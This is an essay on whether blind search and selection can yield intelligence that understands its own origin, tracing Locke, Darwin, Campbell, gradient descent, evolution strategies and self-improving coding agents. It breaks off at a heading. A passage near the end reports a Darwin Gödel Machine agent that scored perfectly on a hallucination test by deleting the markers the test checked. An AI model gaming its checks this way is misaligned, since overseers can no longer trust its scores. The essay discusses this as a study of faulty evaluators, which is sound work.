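# Can blind search and selection produce intelligence that understands how it arose?

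## The question and the terms it uses

Natural selection is the process by which inherited traits that help organisms survive and reproduce become more common over generations. It has no plan and no knowledge of its results. Over more than three billion years, it produced many species, including humans, who worked out in the nineteenth century that natural selection had produced them. Philosophers have long asked how a process that understands nothing could produce beings who understand that process, and part of this puzzle is older than Darwin. The puzzle now applies to artificial intelligence (AI) systems too. Engineers make them by a similar process of trying things out and keeping what scores well, and some of these systems can describe in detail how such systems come to exist.

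Most living things exploit the laws of physics and chemistry ingeniously without ever discovering them. *How Was Nature Able to Discover Its Own Laws—Twice?* (2021) remarks that the simpler ones do not know that there are any laws. A bacterium, for example, can swim towards sugar without a theory of swimming. The puzzle concerns the rare living things that also develop theories of the laws they exploit.

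### Locke's argument and Darwin's reversal of it

The English philosopher John Locke argued that blind processes could not produce intelligence. His argument, in book IV, chapter 10 of *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding* (1690), is part of a proof that God exists. It starts from one's own existence, which nobody can sincerely doubt. Nothing comes from nothing, so something must have existed from eternity, and whatever gets its existence from another thing also gets its powers from that thing. Human beings perceive and know, so either knowledge began at some moment in a world that previously had none, or a knowing being has always existed. Locke rejects the first possibility because things "wholly void of knowledge, and operating blindly" could no more produce a knowing being than a triangle could give itself angles that add up to more than two right angles.

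He then invites the reader to try imagining otherwise. A pebble that has lain at rest from eternity, with nothing else in the world, will stay at rest. If it is set in motion and ground as finely as you please into globes, cubes or prisms, the grains can only "knock, impel, and resist one another". Assembling them into a system adds only "a new relation of position", which cannot give them thought. The argument rests on the causal principle that whatever comes first must already contain every perfection that will ever exist, since nothing can pass on a perfection it lacks.

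Stewart Duncan argues in *Locke, God, and Materialism* that the pebble passage is about what could bring a thinking thing into existence, whatever that thing is made of, rather than about whether brains can think. Locke was agnostic about whether human minds are material, and allowed that God might have "superadded" thought to the matter of human bodies. So if Duncan is right, evidence that brains do the thinking does not count against Locke's argument. An opponent has to show that something without thought can be the ultimate source of something with it.

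Locke's short list of what matter can do includes shapes, motions and collisions, but not copying or anything that would make some arrangements last and multiply while others disappear. Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) added both. The theologian William Paley had thought that only an intelligent creator could explain apparent design in nature. Darwin described another sufficient cause, as *Teleonomy* (2023) recounts.

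Some of Darwin's critics saw what this amounted to and were appalled. Robert Mackenzie Beverley, a Yorkshire magistrate and controversialist, wrote in *The Darwinian Theory of the Transmutation of Species* (1867) that in Darwin's theory "Absolute Ignorance is the artificer". He signed the book only as "a graduate of the University of Cambridge", and philosophers cite him as "MacKenzie", with the date 1868. Beverley said the whole system rested on the proposition that one can make "a perfect and beautiful machine" without knowing how to make it. Darwin, by "a strange inversion of reasoning", seemed to him to think ignorance "fully qualified to take the place of Absolute Wisdom". A reviewer sympathetic to Beverley repeated the line about the machine in *Mr. Darwin's Recent Inductions* (1868) and added an example. A human mind presided over the making of the telescope, the reviewer argued, yet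 Darwin would have us believe that no mind presided over the making of the eye.

Beverley meant the sentence as a reduction to absurdity, but the American philosopher Daniel Dennett adopted it as a summary. In *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"* (2009), Dennett compares a lobster trap with the food sieve that a caddis fly larva builds under water. Both have features that are there for good reasons, and the reasons are much the same. Trap-makers have thought about most of the reasons for the trap's features and explained them to one another. Neither the larva nor the process of selection represented the reasons for the sieve's features, and nothing else did until biologists worked them out. Similarly, a cuckoo chick pushes its host's eggs out of the nest without needing to know why this helps it get more food.

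Dennett pairs Darwin with the mathematician Alan Turing. Before the machines existed, "computer" was a job, and many of the people who did it had degrees in mathematics. Turing showed in 1936 that a device following simple rules for reading and writing symbols could do their arithmetic without knowing what arithmetic is. Dennett's *A Perfect and Beautiful Machine* (2012) calls what Darwin and Turing both found *competence without comprehension*, which means doing something well without grasping why it works. Dennett thinks comprehension is an effect of many competences. He told Big Think that most people assume the reverse, that competence comes from comprehension, and send their children to university on that assumption.

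That last step needs its own argument. The cuckoo is evidence that selection can produce skilled behaviour without understanding in either the bird or the process that shaped it. Locke could accept this and still ask whether selection could produce Darwin, who understood how he arose.

### Search and natural selection

A *search*, a term that covers both evolution and engineering, is any process that tries candidates and keeps or adjusts them according to how well they do. *Variation* produces new candidates from old ones, and the *selection criterion* decides which candidates stay. When someone breeds pigeons for their tails, the candidates are birds, variation comes from the shuffling and mutation of their parents' hereditary material, and the criterion is the breeder's preference in tails. The variation is *blind* even though the breeder has a goal, in the sense that the breeder's desire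 for a finer tail does not itself make a bird with one more likely to hatch.

Natural selection is a search in which nobody has a goal. *Natural Induction* (2024) defines it as adaptation through "the differential survival and reproduction of randomly varying types". Three conditions are enough for it to occur: individuals differ, offspring inherit some of the differences, and some of the inherited differences affect how many offspring an individual leaves. The criterion is reproductive success, but no one applies it; variants that leave more offspring simply become more common. Suppose that in a large population of organisms that reproduce by copying themselves, one in a thousand carries a variant that leaves 1 per cent more offspring than the rest. Each generation multiplies the ratio of carriers to non-carriers by 1.01. Unless chance eliminates the variant, it will spread from one in a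 thousand to 999 in a thousand in about 1,400 generations. As new variants arise on top of old ones and spread in the same way, complicated structures can accumulate.

*Natural selection according to Darwin* (2022) documents that in the first edition of the *Origin*, Darwin himself habitually wrote as if selection were an intelligent being, "daily and hourly scrutinising" every variation. By September 1860 he was telling the geologist Charles Lyell that "natural preservation" would have been a better name. That name would have made Beverley's complaint harder to phrase, because people don't expect something that preserves, such as a sieve, to know anything.

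### How engineers train a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called *weights*. Numbers go in (they may encode a picture or a piece of text), the weights determine how the network combines them, and numbers come out. The weights start out random, so the output is useless at first, and training is the process of changing the weights.

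The usual method is *gradient descent*: adjusting the weights by small steps in the direction that most reduces the network's measured error. A toy network with a single weight *w* shows how it goes. It multiplies its input by *w*; for the input 2 it ought to return 6, so the right weight is 3, but *w* starts at 1. The output is 2, and the squared error is 16. Calculus gives the slope of the error at that point, −16, which means that the error falls as *w* rises. The rule is

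new weight = old weight − step size × slope.

With a step size of 0.05, *w* moves from 1 to 1.8 and the squared error drops to 5.76. Another step takes *w* to 2.28 and the error to about 2.1. The same rule applies to a real network, which has billions of weights or more, and an efficient algorithm calculates the slope for all of them together. In terms of search, the current set of weights is the candidate, the adjustment is the variation, and the error, which engineers call the *loss*, is the criterion. Unlike a mutation, the adjustment is calculated to reduce the error.

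*Pretraining* is the first stage of training a language model, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text. The training program takes a passage from a very large collection, hides what comes next, and has the network assign a probability to every possible continuation. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the true continuation. If the passage runs "Darwin published the *Origin* in" and the network gives "1859" a probability of 2 per cent, the loss is about 3.9; at 50 per cent it is about 0.7. Weights that encode facts about Darwin predict such text better, so gradient descent tends to arrive at them without anyone programming in the facts.

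*Reinforcement learning* makes a model's behaviour more likely when it earns a higher score. No one has to show the model how to solve a problem. For example, the model might write four answers to a mathematics problem, and a checking program might give 1 to the correct answer and 0 to the other three. The average score is 0.25, so the correct answer is 0.75 above average and each wrong answer is 0.25 below. In a common version of the method, the training program shifts the weights to make the correct answer more probable and the wrong ones less probable, in proportion to these differences. The score can also come from human raters, or from another model that imitates them.

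Engineers choose the data, the scoring and the step size, but they do not write the weights and generally cannot say what a given weight is for. Beverley's sentence is therefore half true of them, because they know how to run the process that makes the machine but not how to make it any other way.

### Four grades of understanding one's origin

To "understand how one arose" can mean at least four things, and they demand very different amounts.

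| Grade | A person | A language model |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing what process made one | A pupil says that humans evolved by natural selection | The model states that training on a large body of text produced it |
| Knowing how that process works | A student explains why a 1 per cent advantage spreads | The model explains how the slope of the loss changes a weight |
| Explaining one's own traits by it | Someone traces a weakness for sugar to ancestors for whom sweet food was scarce and nourishing | The model traces its errors in counting letters to having learned from chunks of text and not from single letters |
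| Being able to repeat or redirect it | A biologist evolves new enzymes in the laboratory, or edits a gene that a child will pass on | The model writes and runs the code that trains another model |

These grades of understanding do not have to be reached in order. Breeders redirected the heredity of dogs and pigeons for centuries before anyone had a decent theory of it. Many people know that humans evolved but misunderstand the process, believing that giraffes have long necks because their ancestors kept stretching. Explaining one's own traits is the grade at which it is easiest to fool oneself, because plausible stories about ancestors, such as the one about sugar, are easy to come up with. A language model's understanding is open to doubt even at the lowest grade, because its training text contains many sentences about how engineers train language models. The model can produce a true one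 as a pupil recites a formula, without understanding it.

None of the grades requires knowing every detail of what the process made. Darwin understood natural selection without a sound theory of heredity, and Gregor Mendel's experiments, which held the beginnings of one, remained obscure until 1900. Nobody today can list the connections in a human brain. This answers one argument that self-understanding is impossible, which claims that a mind would need room for a complete copy of itself. Such a copy may well be impossible, but a mind can understand the rule for gradient descent, which fits on one line, without knowing all the weights it produces, which could fill a library. Locke used a similar ignorance in the chapter that contains his proof. He observes that his right hand writes while his left lies still, and he is certain that a thought causes this, though he cannot explain how.

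### Where the disagreements lie

If natural selection made human beings unaided, then blind search can produce a creature that understands its origin, because it already has. Not everyone accepts that selection was unaided. The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris, whom Dennett cites, accepts that selection explains adaptations but holds that the human mind also needed God's intelligence. Even someone who accepts that blind search produced minds like Darwin's can doubt much of what seems to follow.

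Even if we grant that blind search and selection produced such an intelligence once, we still don't know what that depended on. Selection has favored reproductive success in every lineage on Earth, and nearly all of them reproduced without forming theories. The difference must have come from the variation available, the circumstances in which our ancestors competed, or luck.

Another question is whether we should believe the evolutionary account of our own intelligence. The theory of evolution is a product of human brains, and selection favored brains that helped our ancestors leave descendants, not necessarily brains that formed true beliefs. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga concluded that anyone who accepts both evolution and naturalism, the view that there is no God or anything like God, has reason to distrust all their beliefs, including those two. Dennett rejects the premise that selection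 would probably leave us with unreliable minds.

Intelligence does not seem to need to understand how it arose, at least for most achievements. Aristotle and Newton did their work without knowing that they had evolved. It is less clear that a mind could keep improving itself for long without learning what had shaped it.

AI systems change the problem in two ways. First, the people who choose the selection criterion understand the process and have purposes, so "Absolute Ignorance" describes only part of what makes these systems. Second, a language model learns from material that already includes explanations of natural selection and gradient descent, whereas Darwin's ancestors had no such explanations to learn from.

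## What makes a search blind

Locke wrote of things "operating blindly" and Beverley of "Absolute Ignorance". A search can be ignorant in at least three ways. It can lack *foresight*, so that what a candidate will lead to later doesn't affect whether it survives now. Its *variation* can be blind, so that a change is no more likely to occur because it would help. And it can lack a *goal*, so that nothing in the process represents the result it is heading for. For most of its history natural selection has been blind in all three ways, while most of the processes people compare with it are blind in only one or two.

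Richard Dawkins wrote in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) that natural selection "does not plan for the future", meaning that it lacks foresight. Gary Cziko's *Universal Selection Theory*, a chapter of *Without Miracles* (1995), gives an example of how a search without foresight can miss the best result. A drug lowers blood pressure somewhat at a low dose, hardly at all at a medium dose, and most at a high dose. Someone who raises the dose a little at a time, and goes back whenever the effect weakens, will never reach the high dose. Natural selection works in similar small steps, because variants that leave fewer offspring become rarer even if their descendants might have done better.

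Kronfeldner (2009), in *Darwinian 'blind' hypothesis formation revisited*, takes an exact definition of blind variation from the philosopher Elliott Sober. Let *u* be the probability that gene variant A mutates into variant a, and *v* the probability of the reverse. Mutation is directed, rather than blind, if *u* is greater than *v* because a is fitter than A. Ultraviolet light raises mutation rates, and some stretches of DNA mutate more often than others, but neither makes mutation directed. The classic evidence that mutation is blind comes from an experiment Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück published in 1943. They grew many separate cultures of a bacterium, then exposed each to a virus that kills it. If the virus provoked resistance, every culture should have had a similar number of survivors. If resistance arose by chance during growth, a few cultures should have had many survivors, descended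 from early mutants, and most should have had few or none. In one run of twenty cultures, eleven yielded no resistant colonies and one yielded 107.

A goal here means something in the process that represents an outcome and influences what happens. A pigeon breeder pictures the tail she wants, and Dawkins's Weasel program contains the sentence it ends up producing, but nothing in a flock of wild pigeons represents future pigeons.

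In *Evolution Sees!*, Tim Tyler argues that Dawkins's blind watchmaker metaphor fits only early life. He argues that once animals had brains, females chose mates partly by predicting consequences, which brought foresight into selection, and that engineers have since brought foresight into variation. He is partly right about mates, but a female who picks a healthy male predicts at most something about her own offspring. She does not foresee what a thousand generations of such choices will produce, and her preference has no effect on which mutations occur.

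| Process | Foresight | Blind variation | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | None, apart from what choosy animals supply | Yes | None |
| Animal breeding | The breeder's | Yes | In the breeder's mind |
| Evolutionary algorithm | Usually none | Usually | A scoring rule in the program |
| Gradient descent | None beyond the slope at the current weights | No | The loss |
| Reinforcement learning | None in the training rule, though the model may learn to plan | At first, then less and less | The reward |

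An evolutionary algorithm is a program that keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores them, and makes randomly altered copies of the better ones. Its scoring rule is a goal only in a limited sense, and so is the loss in gradient descent. For example, a language model picks up facts about Darwin during pretraining, though nothing in the pretraining loss represents those facts.

Reinforcement learning is hard to classify because variation enters it twice, in the answers the model samples from learned probabilities and in the adjustments to its weights. A network with random weights produces answers unrelated to what will score well. After some training, good answers come up more often because earlier rewards made similar answers more probable. Psychologists and philosophers began arguing in 1960 about whether a search shaped by past success still counts as blind, with human thought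 as their example.

### Campbell's claim that all guidance began as blind trial

The American psychologist Donald T. Campbell (1916–1996) thought blind search extends far beyond biology. In a 1960 paper he described learning, perception and creative thought as *blind variation and selective retention*. Alternatives arise without regard to which will succeed, a test selects those that do, and memory or copying preserves them. Bickhard and Campbell (2003), in *Variations in Variation and Selection*, find the pattern even in a growing salt crystal, where particles move in all directions and those that happen to land in the right position stick.

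People do not seem to think this way. Kronfeldner points out that when August Kekulé proposed that the benzene molecule is a ring, his knowledge of chemistry both helped to suggest the idea and served to test it. She calls variation and selection *coupled* when what decides whether an idea survives also affects which ideas occur. The coupling in Kekulé's case was partial, somewhere between zero, as in mutation, and 100 per cent, at which every new idea would be right and selection would be unnecessary.

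Campbell accepted that knowledge narrows a search, but he claimed that the knowledge itself comes from earlier blind search and selection. Bickhard and Campbell consider the possible explanations for a process that regularly produces results that fit some requirement. The process may be lucky, selection may have removed the results that did not fit, or something may have guided the process beforehand. Any such guidance must itself be either lucky or the product of an earlier selection. Luck is a poor explanation of anything that happens regularly, so guidance always leads back to selection among unguided trials. Cziko, in a passage that Tyler quotes, compares such a search to finding a light switch in a dark room. You grope in three dimensions until your hand meets the wall, then in two, and then in one when you find the moulding along which the switch lies.

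Campbell also explained how guidance passes from one level to another. An animal that feels pain when it touches something hot need not die for its behaviour to improve, because the pain selects in place of death. Callebaut and Riedl, in their preface to a memorial issue of *Evolution and Cognition* (1997), suggest that this idea, *vicarious selection*, may be his most important contribution to the subject. Campbell applied the same analysis to the Logic Theorist, a theorem-proving program of the 1950s, in a discussion reproduced in *Blind Variation as Heuristics that May Fail?* (2020). The program kept any change that made a formula more similar to its target. Campbell called this rule "already achieved wisdom" and noted that it excluded roundabout proofs in which the similarity first has to fall. Anything new in a proof still had to come from blind trials among the possibilities the rule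 left open.

Campbell's argument resembles Locke's but reaches the opposite conclusion. Both trace the knowledge in a thing back to its source, which for Locke was a mind that had always known and for Campbell was selection among trials that contained no knowledge. *The Principle of Blind Variation*, a short restatement of Campbell's thesis, defends it by Ockham's razor, because the theory does not need the alternative, which is unexplained foreknowledge such as design by God.

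Critics complained that no observation could count against Campbell's theory. He wrote that in going beyond what is already known "one cannot but go blindly", and if that is true by definition, we learn nothing about the world from it. Tyler considers this an abuse of the word "blind", since astronomers are not blind merely because they cannot see the far side of the moon. Kronfeldner makes the complaint more precise. When faced with cases like Kekulé's, defenders of the theory stop claiming that ideas arise without regard to their usefulness and claim only that ideas arrive *unjustified*, with no guarantee of being right. Hardly anyone disputes this, and it explains little about how people come to have good ideas. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton, in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, blames half a century of stalemate on both sides' failure to define blindness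 and creativity.

The claim about origins can be tested, however, because it would be refuted by a process that regularly achieves a good fit with no selection in its workings or its history. Cziko considers some candidates in *Universal Selection Theory*. If you put a blank key into a lock and file it where the lock leaves marks, it will fit although you tried no alternatives. He puts the usual way of training neural networks in the same class, since the error determines the change. He concludes that Campbell "does go too far" if Campbell means that every mechanism works by selection today. But people developed keys and training programs by trial and error, so both have selection in their history.

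*Natural Induction* describes a candidate with no such history, a network of springy connections that slowly give way under strain. Occasional disturbances shake the network, and after each one it settles into an arrangement with less tension. Over many disturbances, the connections deform to fit the arrangements they have been in, and the network begins to settle into better arrangements than it found at first. Nothing in it reproduces, and no one rewards it. If this happens in nature on any scale, Campbell's regress need not always end in selection. But eyes and brains are far more complex than a network of springs, and no one has worked out an alternative to selection among blind variants that would explain them.

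### Darwinian by degrees

A process can be more or less Darwinian, though people who argue over whether thought or gradient descent is "really" Darwinian usually expect a yes or a no. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith compares populations that meet the three conditions for natural selection by how far they have the further features that let it build complicated things. He considers how faithfully offspring resemble their parents, whether small changes in an organism make small changes in its reproductive success (which he calls *continuity*), and how much of the difference in reproduction is due to the organisms' own characters rather than to accidents such as where lightning strikes. Each of these runs from low to high, so together they form a cube, one of several diagrams he calls *Darwinian spaces*. Familiar populations of animals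 and plants lie near the corner where all three are high. When copying is too inaccurate, good variants are lost before they can spread, and when accidents decide who reproduces, the population changes only by random drift.

Reproduction comes in degrees too. A human starts as a single cell, so a mutation in that cell affects the whole body. An aspen sends up new trunks from its roots, and it is hard to say whether each one is an offspring or part of the same tree. Pando, an aspen in Utah, has more than 40,000 trunks. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) uses Pando to ask what it could mean to "select" from a set of one.

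That question is especially pressing for gradient descent. Heredity is nearly perfect, and small changes in the weights generally make small changes in the loss, but no two candidates compete, because there is only one network and each version replaces the last. Erden and Faltings (2025), in *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI*, find something like a population inside the network. The random starting weights contain many patterns, a few of them useful by accident, and training amplifies these and weakens the rest. They add that training never produces new variation on top of what it has kept, as evolution constantly does. So gradient descent lies some way from the corner where the pigeons are, and further still if we add Kronfeldner's coupling as another axis. An evolutionary algorithm lies close to that corner because it has a population of competing copies.

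### Random mutation and the gradient

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing proposed building a machine with a mind like a child's and then educating it. Finding a good child machine would take many attempts, and he compared this process with evolution. The machine's structure corresponds to hereditary material, changes in it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He hoped the process would be faster than evolution, because survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure advantages and the experimenter can direct the variation. Turing wrote that the experimenter is "not restricted to random mutations" and, after finding the cause of a weakness, can probably think of a change that would fix it.

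Still, Turing wanted some randomness in a learning machine. His example was the search for a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits, such as 81. Working upwards from 51 is systematic, but in other problems a systematic search may begin with an enormous stretch that contains no solutions. Choosing candidates at random avoids having to work through that stretch first, and needs no record of past attempts. Turing observed that evolution could not keep such a record of gene combinations anyway.

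Gradient descent doesn't require anyone to find the cause of the weakness, because calculus gives a helpful small change for every weight at once. Its advantage over random steps grows with the number of weights. The current weights of a network with one million weights can be treated as a point in a space of a million dimensions, where the gradient picks out one direction. A random step of length 1 is spread about equally over all the dimensions. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of its million components add up to 1, so a typical component is √(1/1,000,000), or one thousandth. Only about a thousandth of the step's length lies along the gradient, and half the time that component points the wrong way.

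Selection can be added by undoing every random step that increases the error. If the steps are small enough that the slope stays the same, about half of them are kept, and each kept step moves downhill by 0.0008 of its length on average. It then takes about 2,500 trials to get as far downhill as one gradient step of the same length. By then, the weights have drifted about 35 times as far sideways as they have moved downhill.

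Yet if we average over many such searches, the sideways wandering cancels out and the downhill movement remains. Stephen Whitelam, Viktor Selin and colleagues (2021) proved a general version of this result in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*. Their procedure adds small random mutations to all the weights, then accepts or rejects them according to the change in the loss. In the limit of very small mutations, a single run behaves like gradient descent with random noise added, and the average over independent runs behaves like gradient descent itself. Their simulations also showed the correspondence at finite mutation sizes, in both shallow and deep networks. Blind variation with selection can therefore move in the same direction as directed variation, though far less efficiently. With large mutations the two differ, because a large random jump can cross a barrier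 that gradient descent cannot.

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Xin Qiu, Yulu Gan and colleagues (2025) found that blind variation can work for one stage of training language models, although these figures suggest it should be hopeless with billions of weights. They used an *evolution strategy*, which makes randomly altered copies of a model, scores them, and moves the original weights towards the copies that did better. They applied it to pretrained models with up to eight billion weights, using only 30 copies in each round. One task was Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers arithmetically to reach a target. The evolution strategy outperformed the reinforcement learning methods they compared it with, and its results varied less between runs.

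It is not obvious why 30 copies are enough. A plausible explanation is that pretraining has already brought the model to a region where many directions lead to improvement, so the effective number of dimensions is much smaller than the number of weights. That would fit Campbell's claim that blind trials do well when earlier search has narrowed the possibilities, although the earlier search in this case was gradient descent.

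### Language models that propose the variants

A language model can also take the place of Turing's experimenter. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system described by Alexander Novikov, Ngân Vũ and colleagues (2025) in a paper of the same name, improves computer programs. It keeps a database of programs and their scores. In each round it selects some of these programs and passes them to a language model, which suggests a modification. A separate program runs and scores the modified version, and promising versions join the database, where they can be selected in later rounds. This variation is not blind, because the model has learned from a lot of existing code what sort of change tends to help. But the model cannot reliably predict which of its suggestions will work, so the scoring still matters.

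AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best previous method, which dates from 1969. On about fifty open problems in mathematics, it matched the best known solution roughly three times in four and improved on it one time in five. It also sped up part of the training of Gemini, the family of language models that generates its suggestions. To test whether the evolutionary part helped, Novikov and colleagues had the model start from the same initial program every time, and the results were clearly worse.

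The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues presented in 2025, applies the method to the system that makes the changes. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine*, a theoretical design that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will be an improvement, which would be the strictest kind of foresight. Such proofs are almost impossible to find in practice, so Zhang and colleagues tested each change instead. They began with a coding agent, which is a language model plus the code that gives it tools and organises its work. The agent edits this code but not the model's weights, and the edited agent then attempts a set of programming problems. After 80 rounds, the success rate had risen from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of repair tasks from real software, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, which covers several programming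 languages. The gains came from changes such as better tools for viewing and editing files.

The system keeps an archive of working agents, including mediocre ones, and any of them may become a parent later. Some ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their own parents, and when Zhang and colleagues made the system build only on its latest version, it did worse. Without enough foresight to know which poor agents will have good descendants, one can keep a variety of them and see which ones do. This is a way past the middling dose in Cziko's example.

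### How fast a directed search adapts, and towards what

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The agents shared their findings and built on the promising ones. They showed that a singularity can form in finite time in a fluid under smooth external forcing. The search took about 88 hours, and formal verification took another 17. Lo and Zhao (2026) open *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* with this example and ask how much faster a population adapts when its members can search for improvements themselves.

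In their model, each individual chooses between two actions. Action *a* succeeds with probability *p*, depending on the state of the environment, and action *b* succeeds whenever *a* fails. Those who choose correctly leave *m* offspring, and the others leave none. Members of a lineage all inherit the same probability *f* of choosing *a*. The environment is the same for everyone in a generation, so a lineage that always chose *a* would die out the first time *b* was right. The long-run growth rate of a lineage is

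log *m* + *p* log *f* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *f*),

which is highest when *f* equals *p*. Any other *f* costs the lineage some growth, which Lo and Zhao call its *regret*:

regret = *p* log(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*)).

This expression is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. When *p* is 0.6 and *f* is 0.4, the regret is 0.081, so the lineage grows about 8 per cent less each generation than it could.

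Suppose that *p* changes from 0.4 to 0.6, and that one individual in 10,000 already has the new best behaviour. In what Lo and Zhao call *Darwinian* evolution, behaviour never changes within a lineage, and the population adapts only as the better lineage outgrows the other. Regret takes about 145 generations to fall to 1 per cent of its initial value, and roughly 28 more if the better lineage starts out ten times rarer. In *Lamarckian* evolution, named after the biologist who thought that organisms pass on what they acquire in life, the badly adapted lineage also closes a tenth of the remaining gap in every generation, which cuts the time to 22 generations. In *agent-directed* evolution, individuals first generate variants of their behaviour, and an evaluator picks the best before learning begins. This takes 6.2 generations with one variant per generation and 3.9 with ten. The returns diminish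 because, in this example, no single variant can close more than half the gap.

Much of this ranking follows from the model's assumptions. Learning and new variants always move towards the new optimum, and only the size of each variant's step is random. Campbell wanted an explanation of where this kind of guidance comes from. The Darwinian case has selection but no mutation, so no new variation arises, and the population never adapts if nobody has the right behaviour at the start. Learning does not always help, either. When it closes only 1 per cent of the gap in each generation, the Lamarckian population takes 223 generations, longer than selection alone, because learning gradually erases the difference between lineages on which selection acts.

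Lo and Zhao then consider an evaluator with the wrong target. They prove that the agent's regret, measured against that target, falls exactly as fast as it would with a correct evaluator, so the search appears to be going well. Its true regret settles at a positive value, and generating more variants only brings the agent to the wrong behaviour sooner. They give an example from the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which one agent was tested for hallucinated tool use, meaning that a model reports using a tool it never used. The agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the test relied on to detect this.

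In the model, the population eventually recovers because actual reproduction continues to favour the lineage that behaved correctly from the start. This can take a long time. If the evaluator's target is 0.55 when the right value is 0.6, the correct lineage has an advantage of only about 0.005 per generation, and would need some 1,800 generations to grow from one in 10,000 to half the population. Recovery also requires that such a lineage exists, and that reproduction in the real environment can ultimately override the evaluator. A developer who trains one model against one faulty test has neither safeguard.

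## What the selection criterion decides

Over many rounds, the selection criterion strongly influences where a search ends up. Lo and Zhao's agents had excellent variation, but with the wrong target they only reached the wrong behaviour sooner. In training, someone writes the criterion down before the search begins, but nobody does this in nature, so biologists infer the criterion afterwards.

*Has Natural Selection Been Refuted?* (Felsenstein, 2007) gives the example of deer that wolves hunt. Mutations change the deer's leg length, muscle strength and eyesight. Deer that escape more often leave more fawns, so helpful mutations become more common. The wolves have no specification for a good deer and chase the ones they find. A deer's reproductive success, which biologists call *fitness*, depends on its circumstances. Long legs are worth less where there are no wolves, and a speed that was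 enough last century may not be enough once the wolves have become faster. A language model's pretraining loss, by contrast, is a formula that engineers chose, and it stays the same however well other models do.

A written criterion can differ from what its author wanted. Natural selection can't go wrong in that way, because nobody wanted anything from it. Breeding lies somewhere in between. Wasserman (2025), in *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection*, recalls that Darwin thought deliberate breeding less important than what he called unconscious selection, in which people breed from their best animals without meaning to change the breed. In Darwin's view, the fantail pigeon began with a keeper who favoured a bird with a slightly bigger tail and had no idea what its distant offspring would look like.

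### The Weasel program

Richard Dawkins wrote the Weasel program for *The Blind Watchmaker* to show how much a selection criterion can achieve when it is applied repeatedly to small changes. Its target is the 28-character line METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL, from *Hamlet*. Each character can be any of 27 symbols (26 letters and the space), so there are 27²⁸, or about 1.2 × 10⁴⁰, possible strings. A computer typing ten million random strings a second since the Big Bang would have tried about 4 × 10²⁴.

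Weasel starts from a random string and copies it many times with occasional random errors. It keeps the copy that most resembles the target, copies that one, and so on. The first run Dawkins printed reached the target in 43 generations.

We can calculate the fewest generations such a program could need. Picking one of *N* equally likely items takes log₂ *N* bits of information, so specifying the target takes 28 × log₂ 27, or about 133 bits. If the program makes 100 copies in each generation and keeps one, selection supplies at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, per generation. The program therefore needs at least 133/6.6, or about 20 generations.

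To see why this is a limit, suppose the program copied every string 100 times in each generation and discarded none of the copies. After *G* generations there would be 100*ᴳ* strings, each as random as the first. The chance that at least one of them is the target is at most 100*ᴳ*/27²⁸. Selection follows a single path through this tree of copies, so it cannot do better than the whole tree. After ten generations the chance is still below one in 10²⁰, and 100*ᴳ* does not reach 27²⁸ until about the twentieth.

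Real runs are slower because many generations contain no improved copy to select. Suppose each character has a 5 per cent chance of being replaced by a random symbol, and only one character is still wrong. Then about one copy in 2,000 corrects it without spoiling another, and correcting that last character takes about 20 generations.

Dawkins warned his readers that Weasel is misleading as a picture of evolution. The program compares each string with a finished sentence, and the 133 bits end up in the string because a programmer typed that sentence in. Nature has no such target. Weasel also gives credit for every correct letter, even in a string that is gibberish, whereas every ancestor of a living animal had to survive and reproduce. In a 2000 email, which his critic William Dembski later published, Dawkins explained that he wrote the program to answer creationists who imagined fitness as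 completely flat except for one vertical peak. Weasel shows that cumulative selection is vastly faster than chance when partial success counts. It doesn't show whether partial success counts in nature, and that question became the centre of a long dispute.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Weasel would fail if strings close to the target scored no better than any others. In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved more generally that all search methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible way of assigning scores to candidates. This result is called the *no-free-lunch theorem*. It assumes that the candidates and the scores both form finite sets and that every assignment of scores to candidates has equal weight, as *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) summarises. It also counts only tests of new candidates, so testing the same one twice doesn't affect a method's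 measured performance.

If three candidates can each score 0 or 1, there are eight possible assignments of scores. Any method, even one that uses the scores it has seen to choose what to test next, finds a 1 on the first test in four of the eight cases, on the second in two, and on the third in one. The remaining case has no 1 to find. When all assignments are equally likely, each score is independent of the others, so the scores already seen give no clue to the rest. *Intelligent Design and the NFL Theorems* (Häggström, 2005) compares this to looking for the ace of spades in a well-shuffled pack spread face down on a table, where no system for turning over the cards is better than any other.

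Wolpert does not think real problems are like this. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he explains that a method's performance depends on how well it is "aligned" with the problems it meets. Averaged over all problems, a method that looks for low scores by always moving uphill does as well as one that moves downhill, so anyone who prefers the second must be assuming something about the problems they expect. Both sides of the dispute about evolution need his warning that justifying a method requires showing both that some assignments of scores are likelier than others and that the method suits the likely ones.

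*Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* derives the necessary and sufficient conditions for the no-free-lunch theorem under arbitrary distributions of problems and concludes that these conditions cannot be expected to hold. For functions of real numbers, *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* finds that the theorem fails except in a few extreme cases.

### Dembski's objection

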